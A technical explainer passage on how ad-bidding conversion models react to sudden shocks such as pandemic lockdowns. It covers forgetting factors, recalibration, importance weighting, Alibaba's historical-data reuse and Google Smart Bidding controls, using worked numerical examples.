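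Some of the monitor's design choices would work poorly in a pandemic. A week after a lasting fall, it compares one bad week with another and detects no change. If a lockdown alters the hours at which people shop, the affected campaigns may no longer count as stable and may drop out of the pool. The monitor also ignores increases by design, so it would not have alerted a seller of exercise equipment that its bids had become too low.

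### A sale, a broken tracking tag and a lockdown

Even a real alarm does not show why conversions fell. If a campaign has 20 conversions instead of 40, a rival's weekend sale may be drawing away half the buyers, a new version of the shop's website may have broken the tracking tag (the code that reports a purchase) for half of the customers, or a lockdown may have made people stop buying. All three cases give a calibration ratio of 0.5 and put the same daily shortfall into CUSUM. The early counts could also look the same if people were merely taking longer to buy.

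With the broken tag, clicks are still worth $2.00 and the bids should not change. In the other two cases they are worth $1.00, but after the sale their value returns to $2.00 within days. Other records can help tell the causes apart:

| Evidence | Rival's sale | Broken tag | Lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in the shop's own database | Fall | Unchanged | Fall |
| Recorded conversions by browser or page | Fall on most | Drop to zero on some, normal on others | Fall on most |
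| Searches and traffic | Mostly unchanged | Unchanged | Change together with conversions |
| Other advertisers | Only sellers of similar products affected | Normal | Many industries affected, some with increases |

Real cases can be less clear than these typical patterns. For example, a tag may fail on every page, and if the fault lies with the ad platform, other advertisers will see the same drop. Zhou and Shariat write that the most common internal cause of trouble is probably a bug in the latest software release, while external causes include failures at exchanges and data suppliers. At Turn, largely separate code handled each targeting method, so when an alarm was confined to one group of campaigns, engineers knew where to look first.

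## Retraining, reweighting and recalibrating after a shock

Once a fall in conversions turns out to be real, the model has to learn the new conversion rate, and engineers have to decide how much of the older data it should still use.

### How much past to keep

The simplest conversion model averages the conversion rate over recent days. Suppose the true rate falls from 4% to 2% and, for now, that conversions arrive without delay. Seven days later, a 30-day average covers 23 days from before the drop and 7 from after it. It gives 3.5%, so the bidder in the running example offers $1.77 for a click worth $1.00. A 7-day average covers only days after the drop, so it gives 2% and the correct bid.

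The shorter window is noisier, though. At 100 clicks a day, seven days give 700 clicks, and the standard error of the 2% estimate is 0.5 percentage points, about twice that of a 30-day window. At 10,000 clicks a day it is 0.05 points, so a large campaign can discard old data quickly and still get a precise estimate.

Exponential forgetting replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. Each day counts θ times as much as the day after it, where θ is between 0 and 1. If the data go back K days:

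weight of the day k days ago = θ^(k−1) / (1 + θ + … + θ^(K−1))

With a long history, this amounts to a simple daily update:

new estimate = θ × old estimate + (1 − θ) × latest day's rate

After d days in the new conditions, the old rate still has a weight of θ^d. The estimate is as noisy as a plain average over (1 + θ)/(1 − θ) days, which is 19 days for θ = 0.9 and 7 days for θ = 0.75.

| Method | Estimate a week after the fall | Bid | Typical error of a $2.00 bid before the fall |
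|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day average | 3.5% | $1.77 | $0.18 |
| Forgetting, θ = 0.9 | 3.0% | $1.48 | $0.22 |
| Forgetting, θ = 0.75 | 2.3% | $1.13 | $0.37 |
| 7-day average | 2.0% | $1.00 | $0.37 |

The last column assumes 100 clicks a day. Forgetting with θ = 0.9 is as noisy as a 19-day average, but it reacts faster at first and takes longer to adjust fully. After a week, the 19-day average would still give 3.3%, against 3.0% for forgetting. After 19 days, the average would be exactly right, while forgetting would still give 2.3%.

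Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, work out which weights are best when many small, random changes alter the data from one period to the next. If βₖ is the weight of the period k steps back, the expected extra error is proportional to:

drift(β) + r × Σ βₖ²

Here drift(β) measures how far the next period is likely to differ from the weighted mix of past ones, and r is the size of the sampling noise relative to the drift. Pooling all the data equally is best when noise dominates. When drift dominates, the best weights depend on how the changes follow one another, and may fall almost entirely on the latest period or decline exponentially.

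Engineers can choose θ by trying several values on past data, predicting each day from the days before it, and keeping the value with the smallest error. But a θ chosen on the quiet months of 2019 may not suit a sudden shock. Jeong and colleagues intend their model for the changes that remain after accounting for trends, seasons and identifiable breaks, which would include a lockdown.

One approach is to discount older data slowly until a detector raises an alarm, and then drop it, as ADWIN does. This suits large campaigns. In the earlier example, with only 100 clicks a day, the CUSUM alarm took at least 17 days. By then, a forgetting factor of θ = 0.9 would have brought the estimate down to 2.3% without any alarm.

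### Continuous training

A click model in production has far more to relearn than a single average. Google's model for search ads has billions of weights and trains on more than a hundred billion examples. According to Anil and colleagues, the model goes through the logs once, in chronological order, and keeps training as new data arrive. It predicts each example before training on it, so its running error always measures performance on newer data it has not yet trained on. Engineers limit how far back the logs go because older data are less relevant. They also discard some non-clicks to save computing time. If they keep one non-click in ten, each one kept counts ten times so that the predicted rates stay correct.

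The speed at which such a model forgets depends on how far each new example moves its weights. Google uses an optimiser called AdaGrad, in which the step for each weight is proportional to:

1 / √(sum of that weight's past squared gradients)

A gradient is the direction and size of the correction indicated by an example. After four times as many similar examples, each change to a weight is half as large. This keeps well-tested weights steady in a stable market, but it could also make the weights for the most common searches adjust slowly after a shock.

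A recommendation model can lose accuracy within a week if it isn't retrained. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) trained a model on data up to the end of 2021 to predict which item a user would choose next. Without retraining, its accuracy was 3% lower after a week and 6% to 8% lower after a month.

Updating on the newest data alone can make a model erratic. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize for Future*, describe a method from the Chinese retailer JD.com that trains three copies of a click model together:

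- The working learner trains on each new batch of data.
- The slow learner is a copy of the working learner from the end of the previous period, such as a day.
- The fast learner is a moving average of the working learner's weights, updated after every batch: θ_fast ← α × θ_fast + (1 − α) × θ_working.

The last formula again uses exponential forgetting, but applies it to the model's weights instead of its data. An additional term trains the working learner to separate clicks from non-clicks by a wider margin than the other two copies do. The fast learner makes the live predictions. Despite its name, it reacts more slowly than the working learner because it averages over past versions.

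Zhu and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example, such as a click, above a random negative one. They trained on each record once, in time order, and tested on the final day.

| Dataset | Ordinary updating | JD.com's method |
|---|---|---|
| Avazu (ad clicks) | 0.7437 | 0.7510 |
| Taobao (ad clicks) | 0.6206 | 0.6320 |
| CIKM2019 (purchases) | 0.7503 | 0.7633 |

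Training took 2.1 times as long, but serving took no longer. The AUC gains are good for click prediction, where researchers count 0.001 as significant, but the Avazu data cover only ten ordinary days and the Taobao data only eight. AUC also doesn't measure the level of the predictions, which the bids depend on.

Conversion models have the further problem of delayed feedback. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a model at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that updates every hour. Each click enters the training data once, after a short wait, with a label for whether it has converted so far. Later conversions train only a separate model of the delay. The two fit together as follows:

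chance of converting within the wait = chance of ever converting × share of buyers who act within the wait

(Strictly, "ever" means within a fixed long window.) In a live test, the method raised revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%.

A shock can distort the delay model's estimates. Suppose a campaign gets 1,000 clicks a day at a 4% conversion rate, and half of the remaining buyers purchase each day. If the rate for new clicks halves overnight, the next day brings 10 conversions from new clicks and 20 from older ones, so only a third of the conversions come within a day of the click, instead of the usual half. TWICE compares these counts with the conversions it predicted for each day's clicks, which would correct for a fall in traffic. But it still predicts 40 conversions from the new clicks, so buyers appear to be taking longer. A delay model fitted to that day alone would put the first-day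 share at a third. Dividing the 1% of new clicks that have converted by a third gives a conversion rate of 3%, when the true rate is 2%. The error arises because the method relies on its stored predictions being right on average, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and those for the new clicks are now twice as high as they should be.

### A small correction on top of the model

If all predictions are too high by a similar factor, there is no need to retrain billions of weights. Engineers can freeze the model and fit a recalibration layer, a simple function that turns its predictions into corrected ones. In Platt scaling, the function has two parameters:

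corrected log-odds = a × predicted log-odds + b

One common way to recalibrate a model is to multiply the log-odds of each prediction by a and add b. When the overall rate falls from 4% to 2% through label shift, the correct values are a = 1 and b = −0.71, so a prediction of 6% becomes 3.0% and one of 2% becomes 1.0%. A hundred recent conversions are enough to estimate the overall rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value. Isotonic regression, the other common choice, fits a step-shaped curve that can take any form that never falls.

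Both methods preserve the model's ranking (isotonic regression can create ties), so they can't correct a ranking that has become wrong. Suppose the exercise shop's clicks used to convert at 6% on computers and 2% on phones, and the two rates swap. A correction that keeps the order can do no better than predict 4% for both. The bidder then offers $2.00 for every click, although computer clicks are now worth $1.00 and phone clicks $3.00. *MCNet* (2025) lists errors that vary between contexts as a known weakness of existing methods.

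*Isotonic Layer* (2026) alternates between training the main model and fitting a correction to that model's frozen predictions. It fits the correction on data from randomised sessions, which should reduce the bias that comes from learning only from what the system selected to show.

In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) tested both corrections on three click models with the Avazu data, refitting the corrections for each test day on the hours just before it. Liu measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual click rates among ads with similar predictions. With six hours of data, about a third of the corrections increased the error, even though each was fitted on at least 620,000 impressions.

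In the worst case, the error more than doubled, from 0.0054 to 0.0112. The model's predictions were too low on the evening used for fitting and too high on the following day, so the correction moved them in the wrong direction. When fitted to 12 hours of data, only 3 to 5 of 36 corrections made the predictions worse, compared with 13 to 17 when fitted to six hours and tested on the same days. With 24 hours, the number rose to between 9 and 11.

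The number of hours a sample covered mattered more than the number of impressions in it. A sample of about 93,000 impressions spread over 12 hours achieved 88% of the improvement from using all 1.9 million. A correction fitted hastily to one unusual evening after a shock may therefore be unreliable. Twelve hours is not a general rule, however, because Liu had only ten days of clicks from 2014, and conversions take longer to arrive than clicks.

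In simulated second-price auctions, the corrections changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%. Effects this small are normal when the errors being corrected are small. In the earlier market with competing bids between $1.20 and $2.80, a bid that is 1% off loses about 0.06% of the profit, but one that is 25% off loses 39%. The loss grows with the square of the error, so the same kind of correction could be worth far more in a pandemic.

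### Weighting old examples

Importance weighting keeps the old data but changes how much each example counts, so that the whole set resembles the new conditions. Under covariate shift, the weight of a click with features x is:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

If computers go from 50% to 80% of the exercise shop's clicks, reweighting counts each old computer click 1.6 times and each old phone click 0.4 times. This doesn't improve a model with separate rates for the two devices, because its rates of 6% for computers and 2% for phones were already right. A model with one rate for all clicks moves from 4% to 5.2%, which is the correct new average.

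Reweighting old clicks to match the new mix makes estimates noisier. If a kind of click made up 1% of the old data and makes up half of the new, each old example of it counts 50 times. An overall average from 100,000 old clicks is then about as precise as one from 4,000 equally weighted clicks. Reweighting can't account for a kind of click that never occurred before, because the old data has no examples of it.

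Under label shift, the weight depends on the outcome:

w(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y)

If the conversion rate falls from 4% to 2%, reweighting gives each old conversion a weight of 0.5 and each old non-conversion a weight of 1.02. The new rate has to come from early conversions or from the label-shift estimate described in the previous section.

Neither kind of weight can correct for concept drift. Suppose the airline's old data contain 1,000 clicks from searches for its name, and 60 led to a booking. Now most people who search for it want a refund. Weights based on x multiply all 1,000 examples equally, so the estimate stays at 6%. Weights based on y lower it, but they change the odds by the same factor for every search, including those by people planning next year's holiday. Only new outcomes can show which searches have changed in meaning, because the old records predate the change.

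### Alibaba's reuse of past promotions

New outcomes arrive slowly, but data from a similar past event already have complete labels. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes using such data at Alibaba. Its shopping site Taobao held 33 promotions in 2022, covering about half the year. Conversion rates fell before each promotion, jumped when it began and then recovered. During one sale in June, the production model predicted a third of the conversions that occurred, so bids based on it would have been far too low.

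The method, called Historical Data Reuse (HDR), has three steps and runs every day.

To find similar past days, the system describes each day by a list of numbers. Six are conversion rates for the three previous days, measured one, two or three days after the click where the data allow. The rest are the shares of impressions for products that typically surge in promotions, such as cosmetics and household cleaning, on those three days and in the first ten hours of the current day. The system then picks the two past days whose lists have the highest cosine similarity to the current day's, a measure that compares the proportions of two lists. For the sale of 9 September 2022, with 6 September as the test day, it picked two days from the August and June sales, with conversion rates that were 82% and 84% of the test day's.

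The retrieved conversion rates were too low, so each old purchase should count about 1.2 times. HDR calculates this weight under the label-shift assumption, using predictions from the first ten hours of the day. To support this assumption, Chan and colleagues compare the mix of customers and products in two sales. The shares of buyers and non-buyers in each group were similar but differed by up to 22%, so the assumption holds only roughly.

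**Fine-tuning.** Training a large click or conversion model twice on the same data tends to overfit it. HDR therefore adds a small module, TransBlock, which learns at the normal speed while the main model barely changes. If p is the ordinary predicted conversion rate, the prediction for the promotion is:

p + v × (1 − p) − u × p

The variable v is the chance that a click which would normally fail converts during the promotion, and u is the chance that a click which would normally convert fails. If the normal chance of converting, p, is 4%, with v = 3% and u = 10%, the predicted chance during the promotion is about 6.5%. The new model is ready at around 11 a.m., so it is unavailable for most of the morning.

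Chan and colleagues tested the method on data from 6 September.

| Model | AUC | Predicted / actual conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Production model | 0.793 | 0.47 |
| Production model without delay correction | 0.826 | 0.54 |
| Production model with a "promotion" feature | 0.801 | 0.48 |
| HDR | 0.875 | 0.99 |
| HDR without reweighting | 0.874 | 0.80 |
| HDR without TransBlock | 0.771 | 0.86 |

Reweighting corrected the level of the predictions and left their ranking almost unchanged, as theory predicts. The production model improved when engineers removed its correction for delayed feedback and discarded the last two days of data. The correction was based on a delay pattern that the promotion had disrupted.

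In a live test during the Double 11 sale in November 2022, HDR raised revenue per thousand impressions by 9%, the conversion rate by 16% and advertisers' return on investment by 11%, compared with the production model. The test is strong evidence that old data can help with a sudden change, because it involved real customers and competitors. The gains also partly reflect the production model's poor predictions. For women's clothing on 31 October, it predicted 14% of actual conversions, while HDR predicted 70%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and Alibaba staff did most of the work.

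HDR helped much less when Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *COTTI*, tested it on data from Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site, for 11 November 2025. AUC rose from 0.790 to 0.800, and the ratio of predicted to actual conversions stayed at 0.93. The production model's predicted conversions were already close to the actual number, so HDR had less to correct. Their own method, COTTI, reached an AUC of 0.813 and beat HDR in a ten-day live test by 3.1% in conversion rate and 2.7% in revenue per thousand impressions, again without confidence intervals.

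### An event without precedent

In March 2020, HDR would still have retrieved two days, because the search Chan and colleagues describe returns the nearest days however dissimilar they are. An ordinary day scored 0.92 in similarity to the September sale, against 0.99 for the days chosen. With conversions down and demand for cleaning products up, the nearest match to a lockdown might have been the run-up to a promotion, when shoppers wait for discounts. Fine-tuning on those days could have lowered the predictions to about the right level but taught the model the wrong reasons for the drop, and a forecast based on the days that followed them would have shown a surge. Leaving the model unchanged when no day reaches a minimum similarity would reduce this risk.

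COTTI would have had other problems in a pandemic. It takes the date of the event from the promotion calendar, and its adjustment during the event can raise predictions but not lower them. In training, it also gives less weight to products far from a customer's usual interests, although purchases in new categories are the ones it would most need to learn from then. With its published setting, an example counts about 20 times as much as one two standard deviations further from those interests. Even in promotions, this weighting meant the model ranked a slightly smaller share of new-category purchases near the top.

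Chan and colleagues suggest looking for data from other settings as well as other times. In 2020, a platform operating in several countries could have used data from a country that locked down earlier. The products and shops would have differed, but the outcomes would already have been partly known.

By the time of the second lockdowns in Europe that autumn, bidders had data from the spring to draw on. Suppose an advertiser's conversion rate was 4% in normal times, 2% in the spring lockdown and 3% in the autumn. Reweighting the spring data by counting each conversion about 1.5 times can correct the overall rate, but it can't account for changes in who was buying. Many people had already bought their gym equipment. Delivery times, which had predicted sales well in spring, may also have mattered less once deliveries were reliable.

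Seasonal events also make it harder to retrieve comparable past days. A November lockdown overlaps with Black Friday, so the two most similar days might be one from April and one from the previous year's sale, neither of which combines a lockdown with a promotion. Before using the spring data, engineers could use the first day's purchases to check roughly whether autumn buyers resembled spring buyers in the products they chose and the devices they used.

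### When the old pattern returns

Forgetting old data helps a model adapt to new conditions but slows its recovery if the old ones return. With θ = 0.75, data from before a 60-day lockdown have almost no weight by its end, so if the conversion rate then returns from 2% to 4%, the model has to relearn the old rate. A model that uses a 30-day average would estimate 2.5% a week after the return and bid $1.23 for a click worth $2.00. Even this assumes that the bidder has kept buying clicks.

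Some changes in ad data repeat. *Distribution-Aware End-to-End Embedding for Streaming Numerical Features in Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2026) divided two public datasets into 1,000 consecutive segments and compared each with the first. The differences rose and fell periodically, so an older segment can resemble the present more than a recent one does, yet exponential forgetting gives the older segment less weight. Chan and colleagues suspect that the "promotion" feature achieved so little at Alibaba because continuous training between sales erased what the model had learned about promotions.

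A temporary correction is easier to undo if it sits outside the main model. Engineers can remove a recalibration layer or a module like TransBlock in minutes, provided they have not trained the main model on the lockdown data. They can also save a copy of the February model and score its predictions alongside those of the current one. If 20 of 500 new clicks convert, that result is about 53 times as likely under a model that predicts 4% for each click as under one that predicts 2%. Choosing between two saved models therefore takes a few hundred clicks, whereas relearning the rate for every kind of search and customer takes far more.

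A model saved before the shock may be only partly right afterwards, because conditions rarely return fully to normal. In Spain, the mix of advertisers on Facebook had nearly recovered by the end of 2020, but prices were higher than before the pandemic. A bid landscape saved in February 2020 would have underestimated prices by then, even if the conversion model saved with it was accurate again, so engineers would need to test the two separately before restoring either.

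## What people can change when the bidder is wrong

A platform's engineers can retrain or recalibrate its models after a shock. Most advertisers can't change the models themselves, only the settings that the platform offers. Google describes these settings in detail for its Smart Bidding strategies.

### What each control does

A slightly extended bid rule shows where several of the controls act:

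bid per click = target cost per conversion × predicted conversion rate × adjustment

With a target of $50, a prediction of 4% and no adjustment, the bid is $2.00, before the usual scaling to meet the target on average.

- Halving the target to $25 halves the bid. A target return on ad spend works in the opposite direction, so raising it lowers bids. The bidder reacts in real time, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies*, but advertisers should wait one or two conversion cycles before judging the results.
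- The budget limits total spending and leaves the forecast alone.
- A bid cap sets the most that the software may bid for any click. In the exercise shop, a cap of $1.20 cuts the bid for computer clicks from $3.00 to $1.20 and leaves phone clicks at $1.00. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* advises against caps because they can keep bids from the level that best meets the target.
- A seasonality adjustment multiplies the expected conversion rate between two dates. Google's *BiddingSeasonalityAdjustment*, a page for developers, allows multipliers from 0.1 to 10.
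- A data exclusion removes the clicks of certain days, and the conversions that followed them, from the data that the bidder uses.
- A pause stops the bids and therefore the supply of new data.
- Manual bidding replaces the forecast with a price that a person chooses. This gets rid of the model's errors, but also of what it still gets right, such as the difference between computers and phones.

Seasonality adjustments were less than a year old when the pandemic began. Shah (2019) announced them for search and display campaigns on 28 August 2019 in *Introducing seasonality adjustments for Smart Bidding*, using a weekend flash sale as the example. Shah (2021) announced data exclusions on 7 January 2021 in *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding*, too late for the first lockdowns.

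### Correcting the same fall twice

Suppose an advertiser knows that its conversion rate has just fallen from 4% to 2%. An adjustment of −50% immediately cuts the bid from $2.00 to $1.00, which is what a click is now worth. But the model also starts to learn about the fall from new conversions. If the adjustment multiplies the model's current prediction, the bidder corrects for the same fall twice.

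The table uses the forgetting model from the previous section, with θ = 0.9 and no delay in conversions.

| Days since the fall | Model's prediction | Bid without adjustment | Bid with −50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 7 | 3.0% | $1.48 | $0.74 |
| 14 | 2.5% | $1.23 | $0.61 |
| 30 | 2.1% | $1.04 | $0.52 |

For about ten days, the adjusted bid is closer to $1.00 than the unadjusted one. After that, the advertiser would do better without the adjustment. A model that learns faster (θ = 0.75) reaches this point after about four days. Delayed feedback makes it come later. If the adjustment stays on until the model has fully learned the new rate, the bid settles at $0.50. In a second-price auction with competing bids spread evenly between $0 and $2, that bid earns about 19 cents per auction, compared with 25 cents for a bid of $1.00.

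Ending the adjustment abruptly after 14 days would raise the bid from $0.61, which is too low, to $1.23, which is too high. To keep the bid at $1.00, the advertiser would have to relax the adjustment gradually, from −50% to about −32% after a week and −19% after two. That requires knowing what the model currently predicts, which an outsider can only infer from bids and click prices.

Google hasn't published how its bidder combines an adjustment with what the model learns while it is active, so these numbers only illustrate the risk. They are consistent with the period Google recommends. Google's *Create a seasonality adjustment* calls the tool ideal for events of one to seven days and says it may not work as well for events of more than 14 days. During a three-day sale, the model has little time to learn, and the adjustment ends with the sale.

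### Why the tool did not suit COVID-19

In *Why you shouldn’t use Google Ads’ seasonality adjustments for COVID-19 fluctuations*, Ginny Marvin, then editor-in-chief of the trade site Search Engine Land, advised against using these adjustments during the pandemic because the outbreak was not a short-term event. An adjustment also needs a start date, an end date and a size, and in March 2020 few advertisers could have given the last two. The current rules limit each adjustment to 14 days, much less than a two-month lockdown.

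A single multiplier also corrects only one kind of shift. When conversion rates are low, multiplying every prediction by the same number closely approximates the correction for label shift. It is unsuitable for covariate shift, and Google's *Finding success with Smart Bidding* says not to use an adjustment when the mix of users changes but conversion rates do not. Concept drift needs a different correction for each kind of click. An advertiser can set separate adjustments for phones and computers, but not for the airline's refund-seekers and new customers.

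Google recommended changing targets instead. Search Engine Roundtable reported that by late March 2020 Google was telling advertisers that significant shifts in conversion rate might require new Smart Bidding targets. In *Navigating the road ahead*, Dischler (2020) conceded that unpredictable changes in conversion rates are challenging for any bid automation tool. Dischler ran Google's ads business, so this admission is more credible than Google's praise for its own software. A month later, in Google's *The Update* (2020), he said that automation handled gradual changes well but that sudden drops might call for new targets.

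None of this advice covers whether to raise or lower the target, which depends on what the model has learned. While the model still predicts 4%, cutting the target from $50 to $25 corrects the bid to $1.00. Once it predicts 2%, the bid is $1.00 without any change, and the advertiser may win few clicks. Raising the target to $100 would then restore the $2.00 bid and the traffic, but the advertiser would lose 60 cents on each $1.60 click, while the platform would gain.

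A lower target can cause the same double correction as a seasonality adjustment, but the lower target has no end date. If the advertiser forgets to restore the $50 target after the model adapts, the bid stays at $0.50.

### Broken tracking and real changes

Data exclusions instead deal with tracking errors, such as the earlier broken tag that missed half of the purchases. Excluding the affected days keeps the model from learning a false conversion rate of 2% and leaves its prediction at 4%.

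The excluded period has to start before the fault, because a conversion lost during the fault may come from a click made before it. Google's *Use data exclusions for conversion data outages* gives an example in which uploads fail from 15 to 18 October and conversions take five days, so the advertiser excludes clicks from 10 to 18 October.

In a lockdown, the low numbers are correct. If an advertiser excluded them, the model would not learn about the fall, and the bidder would keep bidding $2.00 for clicks worth $1.00.

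A lockdown that has ended is a harder case. Google's *About data exclusions* lists website outages as a suitable use. People really do buy nothing during an outage, but those days are a poor guide to the days that follow. By the same logic, an advertiser might want to exclude two months of lockdown data once shops reopen. But Google warns that long exclusions can harm performance, and that results may fluctuate for one or two conversion cycles if a week or more of clicks is affected. It also advises against removing an exclusion later. With the exclusion still in place, the bidder would lack its most relevant data if a second lockdown came in the autumn.

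### Pausing or reducing the budget

Search marketers told a panel covered by Search Engine Land that paused campaigns took two weeks to recover, and they thought it was better to keep advertising. Some paused campaigns had to go back to manual bids. Navah Hopkins, a panellist, said campaigns with reduced budgets returned to normal sooner, and several others agreed.

Google's *Managing Search Ads during uncertain times* was more reassuring about pauses, saying that Smart Bidding "won't have to restart from scratch" because it learns from queries, other campaigns and the account's data from before the pause. Both accounts can be true, since two weeks may well be faster than starting from nothing. In a pandemic, though, the data from before the pause come from a different market, and an airline that has paused everything has no active campaigns to learn from.

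The panel's comparison is uncontrolled. Firms that paused may have been those with closed shops or grounded planes, whose customers would have returned slowly whatever the bidder did. Hopkins also said that clients who kept advertising took advantage of cheaper clicks, which would have helped them even if the bidder had learned nothing more. To separate these effects, an agency would have to choose at random which of several similar campaigns to pause and which to run on a small budget.

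The theory does support the panel for large campaigns. Suppose a campaign cuts its purchases from 10,000 clicks a day to 1,000 during a lockdown. When the conversion rate returns from 2% to 4%, one day's clicks eventually lead to about 40 conversions instead of 20, which is strong evidence of a recovery. A campaign that cuts from 100 clicks a day to 10 gets only about six conversions in two weeks instead of three, so it learns little more than if it had paused.

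If clicks still cost $1.60 and are worth $1.00, keeping the large campaign running loses $600 a day, or $36,000 over a 60-day lockdown. The full campaign normally earns $4,000 a day, so a two-week delay in recovering would cost at most $56,000, and less if the campaign earned something during those weeks. So pausing could be the better choice even if the panel is right about the two weeks. But if click prices fall by 40%, as ad prices did in Spain, a click costs 96 cents and the campaign makes a small profit while the bidder learns.

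The effect of a reduced budget changed on 17 August 2026, when Google began steering budget-limited campaigns closer to their stated targets. Before then, such a campaign could beat its target. *Changes to target based bid strategies*, published by Google, gives the example of a campaign with a target of $10 per conversion that pays only $5. At $10, a budget of $1,000 would buy about 100 conversions instead of 200. An advertiser that wants to keep paying $5 has to lower the target.

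This makes an outdated target riskier, because an advertiser that cuts its budget in a slump can no longer count on the smaller budget to make its bids more selective. The change covers search, shopping and several other campaign types, but not app campaigns. Display campaigns already worked this way.

### What people know and the bidder does not

People learn some facts well before they show up in the conversion data. Suppose a product that normally gets 100 clicks and four sales a day goes out of stock. The shop's manager knows at once, but the bidder needs a day or two of data to detect the change, at a cost of $160 a day, because a day without sales also happens by chance about once in 50 days.

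Google's pandemic guidance recommended marking unavailable products as out of stock, pausing their ads, and excluding regions where the advertiser could not do business. These steps are safer than changing the forecast because they keep clicks that can't lead to a sale out of the data. If the shop kept buying those clicks, the model would come to predict too few sales for the product and would bid too little when the stock returned.

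When a lockdown is announced on Thursday for the following Monday, people also have an advantage over a model trained on past clicks because they know the date. But they may badly misjudge the effect. A seller of exercise equipment might have expected conversions to halve and set a −50% adjustment, when in fact conversions doubled. In the earlier market with competing bids between $1.20 and $2.80, the resulting $1.00 bid wins nothing, so the seller also loses the clicks that would have shown the mistake. Leaving the stale bid at $2.00 would have earned $1,200 per 1,000 auctions.

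People can also override a bidder that was right, for example because they mistake delayed conversions for a collapse. Worried advertisers may also use several controls at once. Cutting the target from $50 to $25 and applying a −50% adjustment immediately lowers the bid to $0.50, which is half the correct bid after a real fall in the conversion rate to 2%.

When changing a target, advertisers can reduce this risk by testing the new setting first. Google lets them save it as an experiment and compare it with the original campaign. But a reliable result takes time, and in a sudden collapse the original campaign keeps overpaying while the test runs.

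Sometimes the best response is to change something other than the bids. The guest author at Search Engine Land pointed out that lower bids give up potential customers, who may be hard to win back later. He suggested making a better offer, or asking for a smaller step than a purchase, such as downloading a paper. People have to make these changes, because an automated bidder can lower its bid for a click but can't add terms such as free cancellation to the offer.

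### Controls in the more automated campaign types

Performance Max, a campaign type that spreads one budget over several of Google's channels, keeps most of the controls. The table shows the controls as of 2026.

| Control | Search | Performance Max | App | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target cost or return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bid cap | In shared strategies only | No | No | No |
| Seasonality adjustment | Yes | Yes | Beta | No |
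| Data exclusion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Promotion mode | Beta | Beta | No | No |

Performance Max advertisers mainly lose the ability to cap bids. Google offers bid caps only in portfolio strategies, which manage several campaigns together, and Performance Max can't use those. An advertiser that distrusts the forecast can therefore lower the target or the budget, but can't limit the price of a single click. Travel campaigns have lost more controls, since they support neither seasonality adjustments nor data exclusions, although travel was among the industries that the pandemic changed most.

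Google also extended seasonality adjustments to app campaigns in September 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), and announced promotion mode in June 2026. Promotion mode lets an advertiser accept a lower return on ad spend and add to the daily budget for 3 to 14 days, after which the settings revert automatically. Google's *Bidding and Budgeting Updates to Scale Your Growth* presents it as a way to capture more sales when demand surges. It could have helped a seller of gym equipment in 2020 who was willing to accept lower returns. An airline would have needed to cut its bids and budget temporarily instead.

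Promotion mode can also make it harder to react to a shock. Smarter Ecommerce's *Google's Promotion Mode is live (Beta)* (2026) reports that while a promotion is running, advertisers can change the tolerance around their basic return target but not the target itself. Promotion mode and seasonality adjustments can run at the same time, but PPC Land notes that Google's documentation does not explain how they interact. An advertiser that uses both for an expected surge may raise its bids twice.
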